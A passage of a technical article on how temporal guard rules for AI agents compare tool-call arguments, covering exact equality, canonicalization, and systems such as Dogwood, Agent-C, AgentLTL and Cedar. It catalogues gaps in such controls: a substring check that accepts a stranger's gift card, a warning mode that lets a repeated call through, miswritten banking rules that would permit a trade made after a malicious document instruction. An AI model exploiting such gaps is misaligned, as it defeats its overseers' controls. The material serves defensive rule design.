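# Comparing Tool-Call Arguments in Temporal Rules for AI Agents: Equality and Canonicalization

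## How a rule compares a value in one tool call with a value in an earlier one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and acts through tools, which are functions that look up a customer, read a file or move money. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and named arguments. Software around the model runs the function and returns the result. It usually also keeps a trace, a time-ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results.

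A single tool call often shows nothing wrong. A transfer to account 7731 looks the same whether the agent read that number in the bank's records or made it up. Developers of agent controls have therefore begun to write rules about the trace as well as about single calls. The simplest trace rules concern only the order of events, for example "some confirmation came before the payment". An agent could satisfy that rule with a confirmation of ten euros and a payment of ten thousand. To require that the user confirmed *this* recipient and *this* amount, a rule needs variables that stand for argument values and link one event to another. Logicians call a language with such variables first-order, so a rule that uses them is a first-order temporal rule. It can be a permit rule, which allows a call when its condition holds, or a forbid rule, which blocks the call instead.

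A rule that links two calls in this way has to test whether two values are the same, but programming languages, databases and payment systems define "the same" differently.

### A legitimate payment that exact equality refuses

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small company. One of its tools, `confirm_payment`, puts a line on the user's screen and waits for a yes. Another, `send_payment`, moves the money. The user reads and confirms "€1,250.00 to anna.ruiz@example.com". The agent then calls `send_payment` with the amount 125000, the currency "EUR" and the recipient "Anna.Ruiz@example.com". This payment service counts in cents and ignores capital letters when it looks up a recipient, so the call would do exactly what the user agreed to. The confirmation tool stores the parts of the line as they stood on the screen, which gives this trace:

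| Step | Tool | Recipient | Amount | Currency | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | `confirm_payment` | "anna.ruiz@example.com" | "1,250.00" | "€" | user said yes |
| 1 | `send_payment` (proposed) | "Anna.Ruiz@example.com" | 125000 | "EUR" | none yet |

The company's rule is that a confirmation of the same recipient r, amount a and currency c must precede every payment. As a formula:

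```
□ ∀r ∀a ∀c ( send_payment(r, a, c) → ◆ confirmed(r, a, c) )
```

The box □ means "at every step of the trace", ∀ means "for all values of", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond ◆ means "at some earlier step". The expression confirmed(r, a, c) is true at a step where `confirm_payment` ran with those three values and the user said yes.

The formula contains no equality sign. The equality hides in the repetition of the letters: r, a and c occur on both sides of the arrow, and each has to stand for one value throughout. Written out in full, the rule requires that for every step i with a payment (r, a, c) there is an earlier step j with a confirmation (r′, a′, c′) such that

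```
r = r′  and  a = a′  and  c = c′
```

The evaluation below uses the strictest sense of equality, where two values are equal only if they have the same type and the same content.

1. Step 0 contains no payment, so the "if" part is false there and the rule holds.
2. At step 1 the proposed payment fixes the variables: r is "Anna.Ruiz@example.com", a is the number 125000 and c is "EUR".
3. The only earlier step is step 0, so its confirmation is the only candidate.
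4. The recipients differ in their first character, "A" against "a". The amounts differ in type, since one is an integer and the other a string of eight characters. The currencies differ too, three letters against one symbol.
5. One failed comparison would have been enough to rule the candidate out, and here all three fail. No other candidate exists. The "if" part is true, the "then" part is false, and the system refuses the payment.

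This is a false mismatch. The logic works as designed, but the rule treats two values as different even though the tool would act on the same thing. Converting both addresses to lower case removes only one of the failures, so the call is still refused. Each field needs its own canonicalizer, a function that maps every accepted way of writing a value to one standard form.

The formula also requires all three values to come from the same confirmation, which is easy to lose when translating the formula into a real policy language. Suppose the user has confirmed €10 to Anna and €1,250 to Ben. If the rule has three separate conditions (the user confirmed this recipient at some time, this amount at some time, and this currency at some time), it lets the agent send Anna €1,250. Each comparison is correct, but the recipient matches one confirmation and the amount matches the other.

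### The same link in Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about agents' actions. Its core is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*; "metric" means rules can set time windows. In AWS's agent platform, AgentCore, the rules run at a gateway between the agent and its tools, where a policy engine records each session's events and checks every new request against them.

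An action can leave up to three kinds of event. A `request` event carries the inputs of an authorized call. A `response` event carries inputs and outputs, and the engine writes it only when the tool succeeds. An `error` event marks a denial or a failure. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses these events for a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account that it has looked up. The rule permits `transfer_funds` if, within the last hour, `get_account_balance` produced a response that satisfies this constraint:

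```
output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
```

On the left stands a field of the past event, on the right a field of the current request, and the colon requires them to be equal. AWS lists three cases:

| Earlier in the session | Request | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no lookup | transfer to any account | deny |
| lookup returned an account | transfer to that account | allow |
| lookup returned an account | transfer to a different account | deny |

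No row covers one account spelled two ways, which is reasonable for these tools. The lookup returns an account number as a string and the transfer takes one as a string, so the agent only has to copy it. If the copy differs in any character, something has gone wrong and refusal is the right response. The payment to Anna Ruiz is different because its confirmation was formatted for a person and its payment call for a machine, so the values normally differ even when nothing is wrong.

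The lookup rule is also narrower than it may appear. It stops the agent from inventing an account. It does not stop a transfer to the wrong customer if the agent looked up that customer too, and it places no condition on the amount. A closer model for the payment rule appears in AWS's *Temporal policies*, where an agent may sell shares only after an approval of the same stock and the same number of shares. On that pattern, the payment rule becomes:

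```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"send_payment", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"confirm_payment"::response{
        eventResource:    resource,
        input.recipient:  context.input.recipient,
        input.amount:     context.input.amount,
        input.currency:   context.input.currency,
        output.confirmed: true
    }
};
```

All the constraints are inside one pair of braces, so they apply to a single event and the rule can't mix Anna's confirmation with Ben's. Under exact equality, this rule blocks the payment for the same reasons as the formula.

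Such a refusal may have causes unrelated to equality, which are worth ruling out first. The confirmation may be older than the window, or it may belong to another session, since a rule is checked only against its own session's history. A policy may also have denied the confirmation call, in which case the engine stored an `error` event, which a condition on `response` events doesn't match. Finally, the dependent request may have been sent too early. The engine records a response shortly after the tool finishes, and AWS advises against sending the dependent request before the response is recorded.

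### The same link in Agent-C and AgentLTL

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different system, Agent-C, built at the University of Illinois, which checks a tool call while the language model is still generating it. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be true. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C makes the model generate an alternative.

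In the formal model, a data value is an integer, a real number or a string. A call's arguments are a map from names to such values, and a tool's output is always a string. The model has no type for money, email addresses or file paths, so the amount 125000 is an integer, "1,250.00" is a string, and the two are different values.

One of their rules concerns a shop's customer-service agent. Before the agent calls `get_order_details`, it must have called `find_user_id_by_email`, and the central condition links the two:

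```
state(order_belongs_to(order_id)) == output(f)
```

Here f names the earlier lookup, and `state(...)` queries the shop's own data. The condition compares the owner of the requested order with the user the lookup found. Neither call needs the owner as an argument, so the rule can link calls that share no field. In a test case, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera. An agent under DynaGuard, a guardrail that relies on a language model's judgment, disclosed the order without a login. Agent-C made the agent identify the user first.

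Kamath and colleagues report that conformance to the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The guarantee behind the 100% covers the specification as written, including its comparisons, which can be looser than the policy. For example, the shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account. The formal version accepts the original method, which it checks against the shop's data, or any payment argument that contains the text "gift_card". This substring test doesn't check who owns the gift card, so a stranger's card would pass unless the tool or another rule checks the owner.

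*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules to score finished traces, block calls and train models. It records each step as a tuple of tool name, arguments, result and position. A basic statement such as `CalledWith(search, {q: "foo"})` holds when the agent called `search` with that argument. Rules can also contain variables, which are quantified over values that a function extracts from the trace. The software substitutes each value into the formula and checks the resulting statements one by one.

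For the payment rule, an extractor could collect the arguments of every payment. It would return a single triple, ("Anna.Ruiz@example.com", 125000, "EUR"), and the rule would then look for an earlier confirmation with those arguments. Exact matching finds none, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. The extractor could instead collect triples from the confirmations, with the rule written as "for every confirmed triple, any payment of that triple came after its confirmation". It would then return ("anna.ruiz@example.com", "1,250.00", "€"). No payment in the trace has exactly these values, so nothing violates the rule and the payment goes through. A payment of any other sum to any other person would also go through. The domain of a quantifier should therefore come from the calls that the rule is meant to control.

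Elkoussy and Perez also let rule authors add their own Boolean functions, called open predicates. An author could use one to replace plain argument matching with a custom test, such as `same_payee(x, y)`. Such a test is hardly necessary in their benchmark, because its tools perform fixed operations on integers, and an integer stays the same when copied from one call to the next.

The effect of a false mismatch depends on what the software does after a failed check. In one setting, AgentLTL blocks the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. The payment to Anna Ruiz would go out on the second attempt, and so would a payment that the user never confirmed. In its enforcing mode, AWS's gateway would refuse both payments no matter how often the agent tried.

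### What the equality sign tests in Cedar

Dogwood extends Cedar, an older policy language from AWS that evaluates each request without regard to history. Cedar's treatment of equality also applies outside AWS's own products, since NVIDIA's OpenShell project is adopting Cedar for its agent sandboxes. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that one reason is that Cedar opens a path to temporal policies.

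The operator `==` is true only if both sides have exactly the same type and the same value. The language manual of Cedar gives examples, of which these matter most for tool-call arguments:

| Comparison | Result | Does the validator accept it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `"Something" == "something"` | false | yes |
| `5 == "5"` | false | no |
| `[1, 2, 40] == [1, 40, 2]` | true | yes |
| `[1, 1, 1, 2, 40] == [40, 1, 2]` | true | yes |

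Cedar's validator is a separate program that checks a policy before use, and running it is optional. If an author compares an integer amount with a string amount, as in the second row, the validator reports an error. Without the validator, the comparison returns false on every request and raises no error, so a permit or forbid rule that depends on it never takes effect.

The last two rows show the opposite error, a false match, in which the rule treats two values as the same although the tool would act on different things. Cedar treats a bracketed list as a set, ignoring order and repetition. This suits a group of people who may see a document, but it can be badly wrong for tool arguments. If a payment tool accepts a list of amounts, [50, 50] and [50] are equal as sets, so a user's confirmation of one payment of 50 would match a call that makes two. Similarly, a copy command with the arguments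 ["a.txt", "b.txt"] would match one with the arguments reversed, which overwrites the other file. Strict equality of types and values does not prevent these matches, because converting a list to a set discards the order and repetition that distinguish the calls.

In a validated Cedar policy, most of the work of converting values to a common form has to happen before the values reach the rule. For amounts, Cedar has `decimal()`, which turns a string into a number. The string must contain a decimal point with at least one digit before it and one to four digits after it, so "1250.00" is acceptable, but "1250" and "1,250.00" are not. In a rule about tool calls, the string has to come from a field of the request. `decimal()` can evaluate such a string, but the policy fails validation because the validator accepts only a string written out in the policy itself. The string functions in Cedar's manual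 match wildcards and parse decimals and IP addresses, but none converts capital letters to lowercase, so a rule can't use them to put email addresses in the same case.

Cedar's rules for `==` may not apply inside Dogwood's `temporal` block, even though every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. According to InfoQ, Dogwood translates a temporal condition into a field of the request's context, and its interpreter fills that field from the event history before Cedar makes the decision. The interpreter, rather than Cedar's `==`, therefore searches for a matching event and compares `accountId` with `toAccount`. This comparison is probably still an exact test, because AWS's documentation refers to equal values, and in the usual semantics of first-order temporal logic a repeated variable stands for one identical value. But compatibility with Cedar doesn't settle how the interpreter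 handles less common cases, such as comparing a number with a numeral in quotation marks or comparing lists with repeated entries.

Rule authors also cannot rely on Cedar's automated reasoning tools to find a comparison that never succeeds, because those tools do not support temporal conditions, according to InfoQ. A rule is easy to test, however, in AWS's `LOG_ONLY` mode, where the engine records what the rule would decide without enforcing it. Testing a few pairs like those in the table above will show how a given pair of tools behaves.

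### When the rule compares the wrong fields

Questions about equality arise only after the author has picked the right two fields. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents a set of rules for an imaginary private-banking agent, and in the copy of the post on the AI hub of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, one of the rules misses its target. The text requires the `portfolio_id` in a trade to match a portfolio that `get_client_profile` returned earlier. A table gives the expected decisions: if the lookup returned port-8821, a trade in port-8821 is allowed and a trade in port-3347 is denied. Yet the rule links the two calls by this comparison alone:

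```
input.profile_id: context.input.profile_id
```

The condition compares the profile that the agent asked about, on the left, with the profile named in the trade, on the right. Neither value identifies a portfolio. Suppose both profiles are C-17 and the agent, misled by a malicious instruction in a document, trades in port-3347. The condition holds under any definition of equality, strict or loose, so the rule permits the trade. If `execute_trade` has no `profile_id` argument, the right side has no value, and the rule has no basis for allowing the trade that the table shows as allowed.

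Substituting `output.portfolio_id` and `context.input.portfolio_id` would still leave a problem, because the post says the lookup returns a client's portfolio IDs, in the plural. If they arrive as a list, the rule compares a list with a single string, which is always false in Cedar. The rule needs to check that the portfolio in the trade is among those returned. Equality would also work if the lookup returned one portfolio per call, just as AWS's account rule works because `get_account_balance` returns a single `accountId`.

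A permit rule that compares values correctly still can't stop a call that another rule permits. Dogwood allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and every rule in the banking post is a permit rule. One of them permits any trade that costs less than 25,000, with no other condition. If the rules are loaded together, a trade of 15,000 in port-3347 is allowed whether or not the portfolio rule applies. Someone who wants the link to hold for every trade can write a forbid rule that blocks trades without it, or put all the conditions into one permit rule.

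The post's rule for capping trading volume uses the wrong event. The post's table adds up trades until they pass $60,000, but the printed rule adds up the `cost` argument of requests to `get_market_price`, the tool that looks up prices, so it never counts the trades. A similar cap in AWS's documentation correctly sums the `amount` argument of `transfer_funds` requests, which are the requests it is meant to limit.

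A rule can also end up comparing a value with itself. AWS notes that when a temporal condition names the action the engine is authorizing, the current request counts among the events. Suppose a rule is meant to permit payments only to people the agent has paid before, and its condition requires a `send_payment` *request* with the same recipient. The current request meets that condition, so the rule permits every payment, including the first one to a stranger. A condition on `response` events avoids this, because the current call has not produced a response yet.

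The same test detects all of these errors. A tester takes a trace that the full set of rules permits, changes only the value that a rule is supposed to protect (the portfolio, the recipient, or the trade size) to one the rule should reject, and reruns the trace. If the decision stays the same, the rules do not depend on that value, and no canonicalizer can fix that.

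## Deciding when two values count as the same

The payment to Anna Ruiz failed because the rule compared spellings, while the payment service acts on what the spellings stand for. A canonicalizer fixes this by providing a test for sameness that is looser than exact equality but still behaves like equality, which the logic requires whenever a variable occurs twice in a rule.

### What a canonicalizer defines

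Call the canonicalizer c. Two values x and y match if

```
c(x) = c(y)
```

In the payment example, c converts each recipient's address to lower case, so "Anna.Ruiz@example.com" and "anna.ruiz@example.com" have the same standard form and match.

Matching in this sense is always an equivalence relation, whatever c does to the values:

- Every value matches itself, because c(x) = c(x).
- Order does not matter. If c(x) = c(y), then c(y) = c(x).
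- Two values that match a third match each other. If c(x) = c(y) and c(y) = c(z), then c(x) = c(z).

All three properties follow from the plain equality of the outputs. The proof requires only that c be a function, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so it doesn't show that c is a good choice. For example, a function that turns every value into the letter "x" also defines an equivalence relation, but under it any confirmation covers any payment.

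In some systems, c isn't even a function. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system that generates and verifies policy code for agents. It uses a language model to extract the policies' arguments from the agent's data, because ordinary code would be less flexible. A model could read the same invoice line as "Acme Ltd" today and "ACME Limited" tomorrow, so a value wouldn't reliably match itself. Storing the model's first answer for each input and reusing it makes this step a function again, but doesn't make it more accurate.

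Unreadable values can also cause false matches. If a parser for amounts returns `null` for every string it can't parse, "n/a" and "twelve fifty" match, and a confirmation with one unreadable amount counts as confirming a payment with another. A safer layer raises an error instead of comparing such values. Then c defines an equivalence relation on the values it accepts.

### Idempotence, and one canonicalizer per argument

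A canonicalizer should be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once: c(c(x)) = c(x). The proof above does not need this, but a working system does, because it sometimes normalizes a value that is already normalized. This happens when an agent copies an address from a normalized log, or when two gateways in a row apply the same canonicalization layer.

A canonicalizer that reads a string as euros and multiplies by 100 turns "1250.00" into 125000. If a log stores this number as the string "125000" and the canonicalizer reads it again, the result is 12500000, and a confirmation of €1,250 matches a payment of €125,000. One fix is to include the unit in the standard form, as in `{"cents": 125000}`, so that the canonicalizer can detect it and return it unchanged.

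A canonicalizer can also fail to be idempotent even when each of its steps is. Suppose a layer for company names removes a final full stop and then trims spaces at the ends. Given "Acme. ", the first step does nothing because the string ends in a space, and the second returns "Acme.". A second pass would return "Acme", which is what the layer returns for "Acme." in one pass. So "Acme. " and "Acme." do not match, although they differ only by a space that the layer was built to ignore. Swapping the two steps fixes this example, but "Acme ." then becomes "Acme ", with a space at the end, so the layer has to repeat the steps until nothing changes.

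Each argument needs its own canonicalizer because a harmless change in one field can be a serious error in another. Leading zeros can be removed from an amount but not from an account number, where "0077" and "77" may be different accounts. Converting to lower case works for recipients in this payment service but would corrupt a password. The data type alone isn't enough to choose a canonicalizer, since one tool's integer may count cents and another's may count euros.

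The canonicalization function therefore has to depend on the field, meaning the tool and the argument name. A value x in field f matches a value y in field g when c_f(x) = c_g(y), where c_f and c_g are the functions for those fields. In the example, the function for the amount in `confirm_payment` converts "1,250.00" to 125000, while the one for `send_payment` returns its integer unchanged. Matching is still an equivalence relation, now between values labeled with their fields.

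### The tool as the standard

What makes one canonicalizer better than another? The rule exists to control what a tool does, so the tool supplies the standard. Two values are the same for a tool if the tool does the same thing with both, when all its other arguments and the state of the system are equal. Write this as x ≈ y. A correct canonicalizer then meets two requirements:

```
if c(x) = c(y), then x ≈ y        (no false matches)
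if x ≈ y, then c(x) = c(y)        (no false mismatches)
```

A canonicalizer must keep values separate when the tool distinguishes them and merge values when the tool treats them as the same. Either requirement is trivial to meet on its own. Leaving every value unchanged satisfies the first, and turning every value into "x" satisfies the second.

A specification is incomplete unless it requires both that equivalent values share a canonical form and that different values have different forms. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a control layer that converts each of an agent's actions to a canonical form before authorizing it. Its invariants require that every action have exactly one canonical form, that equivalent actions share a form, and that the conversion be deterministic. A function that converts every action to "x" would satisfy all three. *Faramesh* states that any change of meaning yields a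 different form, but only in a remark beside an example. This requirement matters more for security, because without it the approval of one action could authorize another.

A rule's author also has to decide which of a tool's effects count. *Faramesh* traces three versions of a call that sends an email. They differ in the order of their fields, and one also has an empty metadata field and a space after the text "ok". All three receive the same canonical form, even though one recipient gets an extra space. That hardly matters in an email, but it can matter when a tool writes files. In Markdown, a common text format, two spaces at the end of a line produce a line break.

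Software can rarely test x ≈ y directly. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), better known as RFC 3986, explains why for web addresses and similar identifiers. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) Two addresses should presumably be equivalent when they identify the same resource, but a program can't compare two resources without full knowledge or control of them. It compares the written addresses instead, using whatever rules the standards provide. Someone who writes rules for an agent is often better placed, because they can read the tool's code or send two spellings to a test copy of the tool. If the tool treats the spellings differently, they shouldn't count as the same, but no number of pairs treated alike shows that untested pairs would be too.

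Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much a canonicalizer's errors matter. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a program that checks traces against first-order temporal rules. Their canonicalizer uses keywords in tool names to sort tools into classes such as "financial" or "approval", and the rules then require an approval before a risky action. On 54 hand-labeled names, 90% of the classes it assigned were right (precision 0.90), and it found 84% of the classes it should have assigned (recall 0.84).

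An earlier version of the mapping treated the letters "ack" (for "acknowledge") in a tool's name as a sign of approval, which matched unrelated Slack tools. It also counted some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. Across four versions of the mapping, with the same logic each time, the rules flagged between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful attacks and between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs.

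Their general rules also use very coarse matching. In one recorded run, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The canonicalizer drops the arguments and keeps only each action's class and the run number, so MonPoly receives approval(395) followed by destructive(395) and raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if the confirmation had been for one record and the deletion for another.

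### Normalizing the trace instead of changing the engine

To implement the looser equality, either the engine can test for matching wherever it used to test for equality, or a normalization layer can rewrite the trace and leave the engine unchanged. Normalization is often the only option because many engines support only exact comparison. Both methods give the same verdict if one condition holds.

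Let σ be the trace, and let c(σ) be the trace after the layer has replaced every argument with its standard form. Leaving currency aside, the payment rule contains expressions such as confirmed(r, a). On the loose reading, confirmed(r, a) is true at a step if the step contains a confirmation whose recipient matches r and whose amount matches a. An equality sign in the rule likewise means "matches". The result is:

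Evaluating a rule on σ under the loose reading gives the same truth value as evaluating it on c(σ) with plain equality, provided that every other predicate in the rule gives the same answer for matching values.

The rule's constants also have to go through c. The proof is by induction on the formula, starting with the smallest expressions and then covering each way of building larger ones. Throughout the proof, a variable that stands for v on the raw trace stands for c(v) on the normalized trace.

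1. **Events and equality.** On the raw trace, the engine asks whether the value v matches the value w in the event, that is, whether c(v) = c(w). On the normalized trace it compares c(v) with c(w) by plain equality, which is the same test.
2. **Other predicates**, such as "a is more than 1,000 euros". The raw evaluation applies the predicate to v and the normalized one applies it to c(v). Because c is idempotent, v matches c(v), so the proviso guarantees the same answer.
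3. **"And", "or", "not" and "if … then".** The parts have the same truth values in both evaluations, so the combinations do too.
4. **Temporal operators.** The layer changes what is inside a step but not the number, order or times of the steps. "At some earlier step" therefore covers the same steps in both traces.
5. **Quantifiers.** The raw evaluation tries every value v, and the normalized one tries every c(v). Each raw value has a standard form, and each standard form in the range comes from some raw value. A counterexample to "for all values" on one side therefore gives a counterexample on the other.

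Every rule has finitely many such pieces, so the result holds for the whole rule. In the payment example, both steps of the normalized trace contain the recipient "anna.ruiz@example.com" and the amount 125000, so an engine that uses exact equality allows the payment.

Logic textbooks use a similar construction. The Open Logic Project's textbook, for example, builds a model in which all provably equal terms become a single object. This works only because a predicate that holds of one such term also holds of the others, which is the same proviso as before.

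Because of its fourth step, the proof also does not apply as it stands to a layer that deletes events. Kekatos and colleagues drop events that belong to none of their classes, and they justify this separately. They argue that empty steps in between do not affect a condition that checks only whether something happened earlier, with no time limit. For rules with time windows, they keep the actual clock times.

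Canonicalization can also break rules that count events. One of their rules allows at most two actuations of a device within six hours. The rule counts distinct pairs of arguments, and their log gives each actuation its own number as the second argument, as in (7, 1), (7, 2) and (7, 3). If a canonicalization layer removed these numbers as noise, three actuations would count as one, and the limit would never be enforced.

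### Predicates and constants that break the result

How much work the proviso creates depends on the rule language. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) allows arbitrary computable relations between values, and contrasts this with an earlier logic by Hallé and Villemaire that has only equality. The proviso holds automatically in a language with only equality, but languages for agents tend to be richer. Kamath and colleagues let conditions in Agent-C use arithmetic, join strings and measure a string's length, so a condition can distinguish "1,250.00" from "1250.00", which is one character shorter. The policy engine that Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Sapien* (2026), developed at Google, is more permissive still. A language model writes a policy for each task, and a condition on an argument can be any Python function.

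A wildcard pattern is the most common way to violate the proviso. Suppose the company gives contractors addresses that begin with "EXT-", and a forbid rule blocks payments to any recipient that matches "EXT-*". On the raw trace, the pattern matches "EXT-ben@example.com" but not "ext-ben@example.com", although the payment service sends both payments to the same person. Once the normalization layer puts every address in lower case, the pattern matches none of them and the rule blocks nothing. The author has to rewrite the pattern as "ext-*".

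Ordering tests on raw strings fail less visibly. Most programming languages compare strings character by character, and a comma sorts before any digit, so the test "greater than 1200.00" is true of the string "1250.00" but false of "1,250.00", even though both represent the same amount. After normalization to cents, both exceed the limit of 120000. Berners-Lee likewise recommends converting an internet address to a number and filtering on that number, not on the beginning or end of the string. Many systems accept 2130706433 as another way to write 127.0.0.1, and a pattern that begins with "127." will not catch it.

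The limit of 120000 is a constant written in the rule, and it is easy to normalize the events but forget the constants. Two rules from Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the errors that would result. The first, about an agent that gave a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock, raises an alarm at any grant with p = 1, where 1 means "permanent", unless consent came first. If a layer rewrites the 1 in the trace as "permanent" but the rule still contains 1, the comparison is always false and the rule never raises an alarm. The second flags temperature settings above 28 in a building, except during maintenance. If the layer converts degrees to tenths of a degree, an ordinary setting of 21 becomes 210 and is flagged. Software that loads the rules can prevent such errors by passing each constant through the canonicalizer of the field it is compared with. For a limit, c must also preserve order,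 as the conversion from euros to cents does.

Some constants stay wrong even after normalization. Tiffany and colleagues report a failure in which a generated policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", taken from the user's request, while the database held "London Luxury". The model that writes the policy is given only the request and the tools' documentation, not the data, so it has to guess. Changing case or punctuation can't make the two names match, and deciding whether they refer to the same hotel requires entity resolution. Across four models, agents completed between one and five fewer of 97 tasks with these policies than without them, partly because of wrong guesses about formats and values.

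### Why a tolerance is not a kind of equality

Matching amounts within a tolerance, for example to allow for rounding or a small fee, is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive. Suppose two amounts match if they differ by at most 0.50. Then 100.00 matches 100.50, and 100.50 matches 101.00, but 100.00 does not match 101.00. No canonicalizer can produce this kind of matching, since every canonicalizer defines an equivalence relation.

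In a rule that links three events, the verdict then depends on the wording. Say an invoice is for 100.00, the user confirms 100.50, and the agent proposes to pay 101.00. One author requires that the payment match a confirmation and that this confirmation match an invoice. Each link is within 0.50, so the payment goes through. Another author writes the rule with one repeated variable:

```
□ ∀a ( send_payment(a) → ◆ ( confirmed(a) ∧ ◆ invoiced(a) ) )
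```

The sign ∧ means "and". Here the payment fixes a at 101.00, and the engine compares both earlier events with that value. The confirmation passes, but the invoice differs by 1.00, so the engine refuses the payment. If the comparison were an equivalence relation, the two wordings would always give the same verdict. An engine can safely rearrange equality comparisons to save time, but doing so here could also change the verdict.

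A rule that permits any payment within 0.50 of an earlier one lets the amount drift over a long chain of payments. An agent that starts at 100.00 can reach 200.00 after 200 further payments without breaking the rule.

Rounding to the nearest whole euro is a canonicalizer, but it draws boundaries in arbitrary places. It separates 100.49 from 100.51 and merges 99.51 with 100.49. A better design keeps equality exact and states the tolerance as an explicit condition against one fixed reference. For example, the payment may differ from the invoice by at most 50 cents. This condition meets the proviso if it is computed on normalized amounts, and small differences can't accumulate because every payment is compared with the invoice.

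The same holds for similarity between strings. If names match when one letter differs, "Anna" matches "Anne" and "Anne" matches "Arne", but "Anna" and "Arne" differ in two letters. A language model's judgments of whether two values "mean the same" are not guaranteed to be transitive either, or even to stay the same when the values are swapped. Policies in Sapien can use a model's answers to such yes-or-no questions, but only to narrow what the rest of the policy allows. Tiffany and colleagues assume in their security tests that an attacker always gets a yes.

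### Two standard treatments of identifier comparison

Internet engineers met these problems long before AI agents did. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet standards, published its advice as RFC 6943. In it, Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, sorts identifiers by how far people agree on comparing them:

| Class | Comparison | Thaler's example | In the payment example |
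| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | byte by byte | binary IP addresses | the amount as an integer number of cents |
| Definite | one specified algorithm | the "http" in a web address, in any mix of capitals | the recipient, given that the service ignores capitals |
| Indefinite | no single agreed algorithm | human names | the payee's name on an invoice |

Thaler counts email addresses as typically indefinite, because each domain decides how to read the part before the "@". The table puts the recipient one class higher only because one payment service has decided how to read that part for its own lookups. The classification therefore applies to a particular tool's field, and the same address may belong to a different class in another tool. Thaler advises against using indefinite identifiers in any system that uses the same identifiers both to allow and to deny access.

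Several of his warnings concern false matches that remain even after careful normalization. An argument may accept two kinds of identifier, such as a port number or a service name, and comparison is then definite only if a clear rule decides which kind a given string is. An identifier may also be unique only within one system. Customer 42 in the sales database may not be customer 42 in the billing system, so a rule that links the two must include the system's name in the value. Identifiers can also be reassigned. If Bob leaves the company and another Bob later receives bob@example.com, a confirmation from last year and a payment today contain identical strings but refer to different people. No function of the string alone can distinguish them, so the rule needs a time limit or an account number that is never reused.

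Thaler also recommends checking that an identifier is valid during or after canonicalization, not before. Some conversions turn an unusual character into an ordinary "@" or full stop, so an attacker could get a separator past a check made before conversion.

RFC 3986 arranges methods of comparison as a ladder. The lowest rung is cheap and produces the most false mismatches. Each higher rung uses more knowledge, costs more and misses fewer true matches:

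| Rung | What it relies on | Example for web addresses | Counterpart for a payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple string comparison | the characters alone | identical addresses | identical recipients |
| Syntax-based | rules of the general format | capitals in the host name do not matter | "1,250.00" and "1250.00" are one number |
| Scheme-based | rules of one particular scheme | "http" uses port 80 unless told otherwise | this service counts in cents |
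| Protocol-based | results of using the identifier | one address redirects to the other | a lookup returns one account for both recipients |

Berners-Lee states the goal as keeping false mismatches few while strictly avoiding false matches. That suits permit rules better than forbid rules. It also means that a lower rung is sometimes better than the highest one. An expired IETF draft on internationalized web addresses requires simple string comparison when an address is used only as a name and not to fetch anything. Laire pointed out in a 2021 discussion that the newer URL specification differs from RFC 3986 on when percent-encoded characters are equivalent. A canonicalizer therefore has to follow the rules that the tool implements, which may differ from those in the best-known standard.

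A later draft by Masinter notes that each further normalization produces larger sets of equivalent values, which makes matching coarser. Once two values have become identical, any later function treats them identically, so a finer step at the end of the chain can't undo a coarse one at the start. For example, if a gateway converts every argument to lower case before the canonicalizers for individual fields run, those canonicalizers can't distinguish two passwords or case-sensitive account codes that differed only in capitals.

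The ladder lets each program choose its own rung, and Thaler thinks this can be dangerous. In his example, a company's software treats the account name "alice#stuff" as different from "alice", while the account service ignores everything after the "#". An employee registers "alice#stuff", obtains a valid security token for it from the company, and uses the token to open Alice's account. Neither comparison is unreasonable by itself, but only the service's comparison determines which account opens.

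## When looser matching permits too much and when it blocks too much

Suppose a normalization layer removes dots from the part of an email address before the "@", because some mail providers ignore them there, but the payment service treats anna.ruiz@example.com and annaruiz@example.com as different customers. Matching the two addresses makes a permit rule too loose and a forbid rule too strict. If a rule permits payments only to recipients the user has confirmed, confirming one customer also permits payments to the other, so money can go to a stranger. If a rule forbids payments to recipients the user has blocked, blocking one customer also stops payments to the other, so a legitimate invoice can stay unpaid until someone notices.

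### The four cases

A canonicalizer can also wrongly treat two spellings of one recipient as different recipients, so there are four cases. In this table, the service ignores capitalization but not full stops.

| | Permit rule: pay only recipients the user has confirmed | Forbid rule: never pay a recipient the user has blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False match: "anna.ruiz@…" and "annaruiz@…" | The user confirmed "anna.ruiz@…". A payment to "annaruiz@…", a stranger, goes through. The rule permits too much. | The user blocked "annaruiz@…". The rule refuses a payment to "anna.ruiz@…". It blocks too much. |
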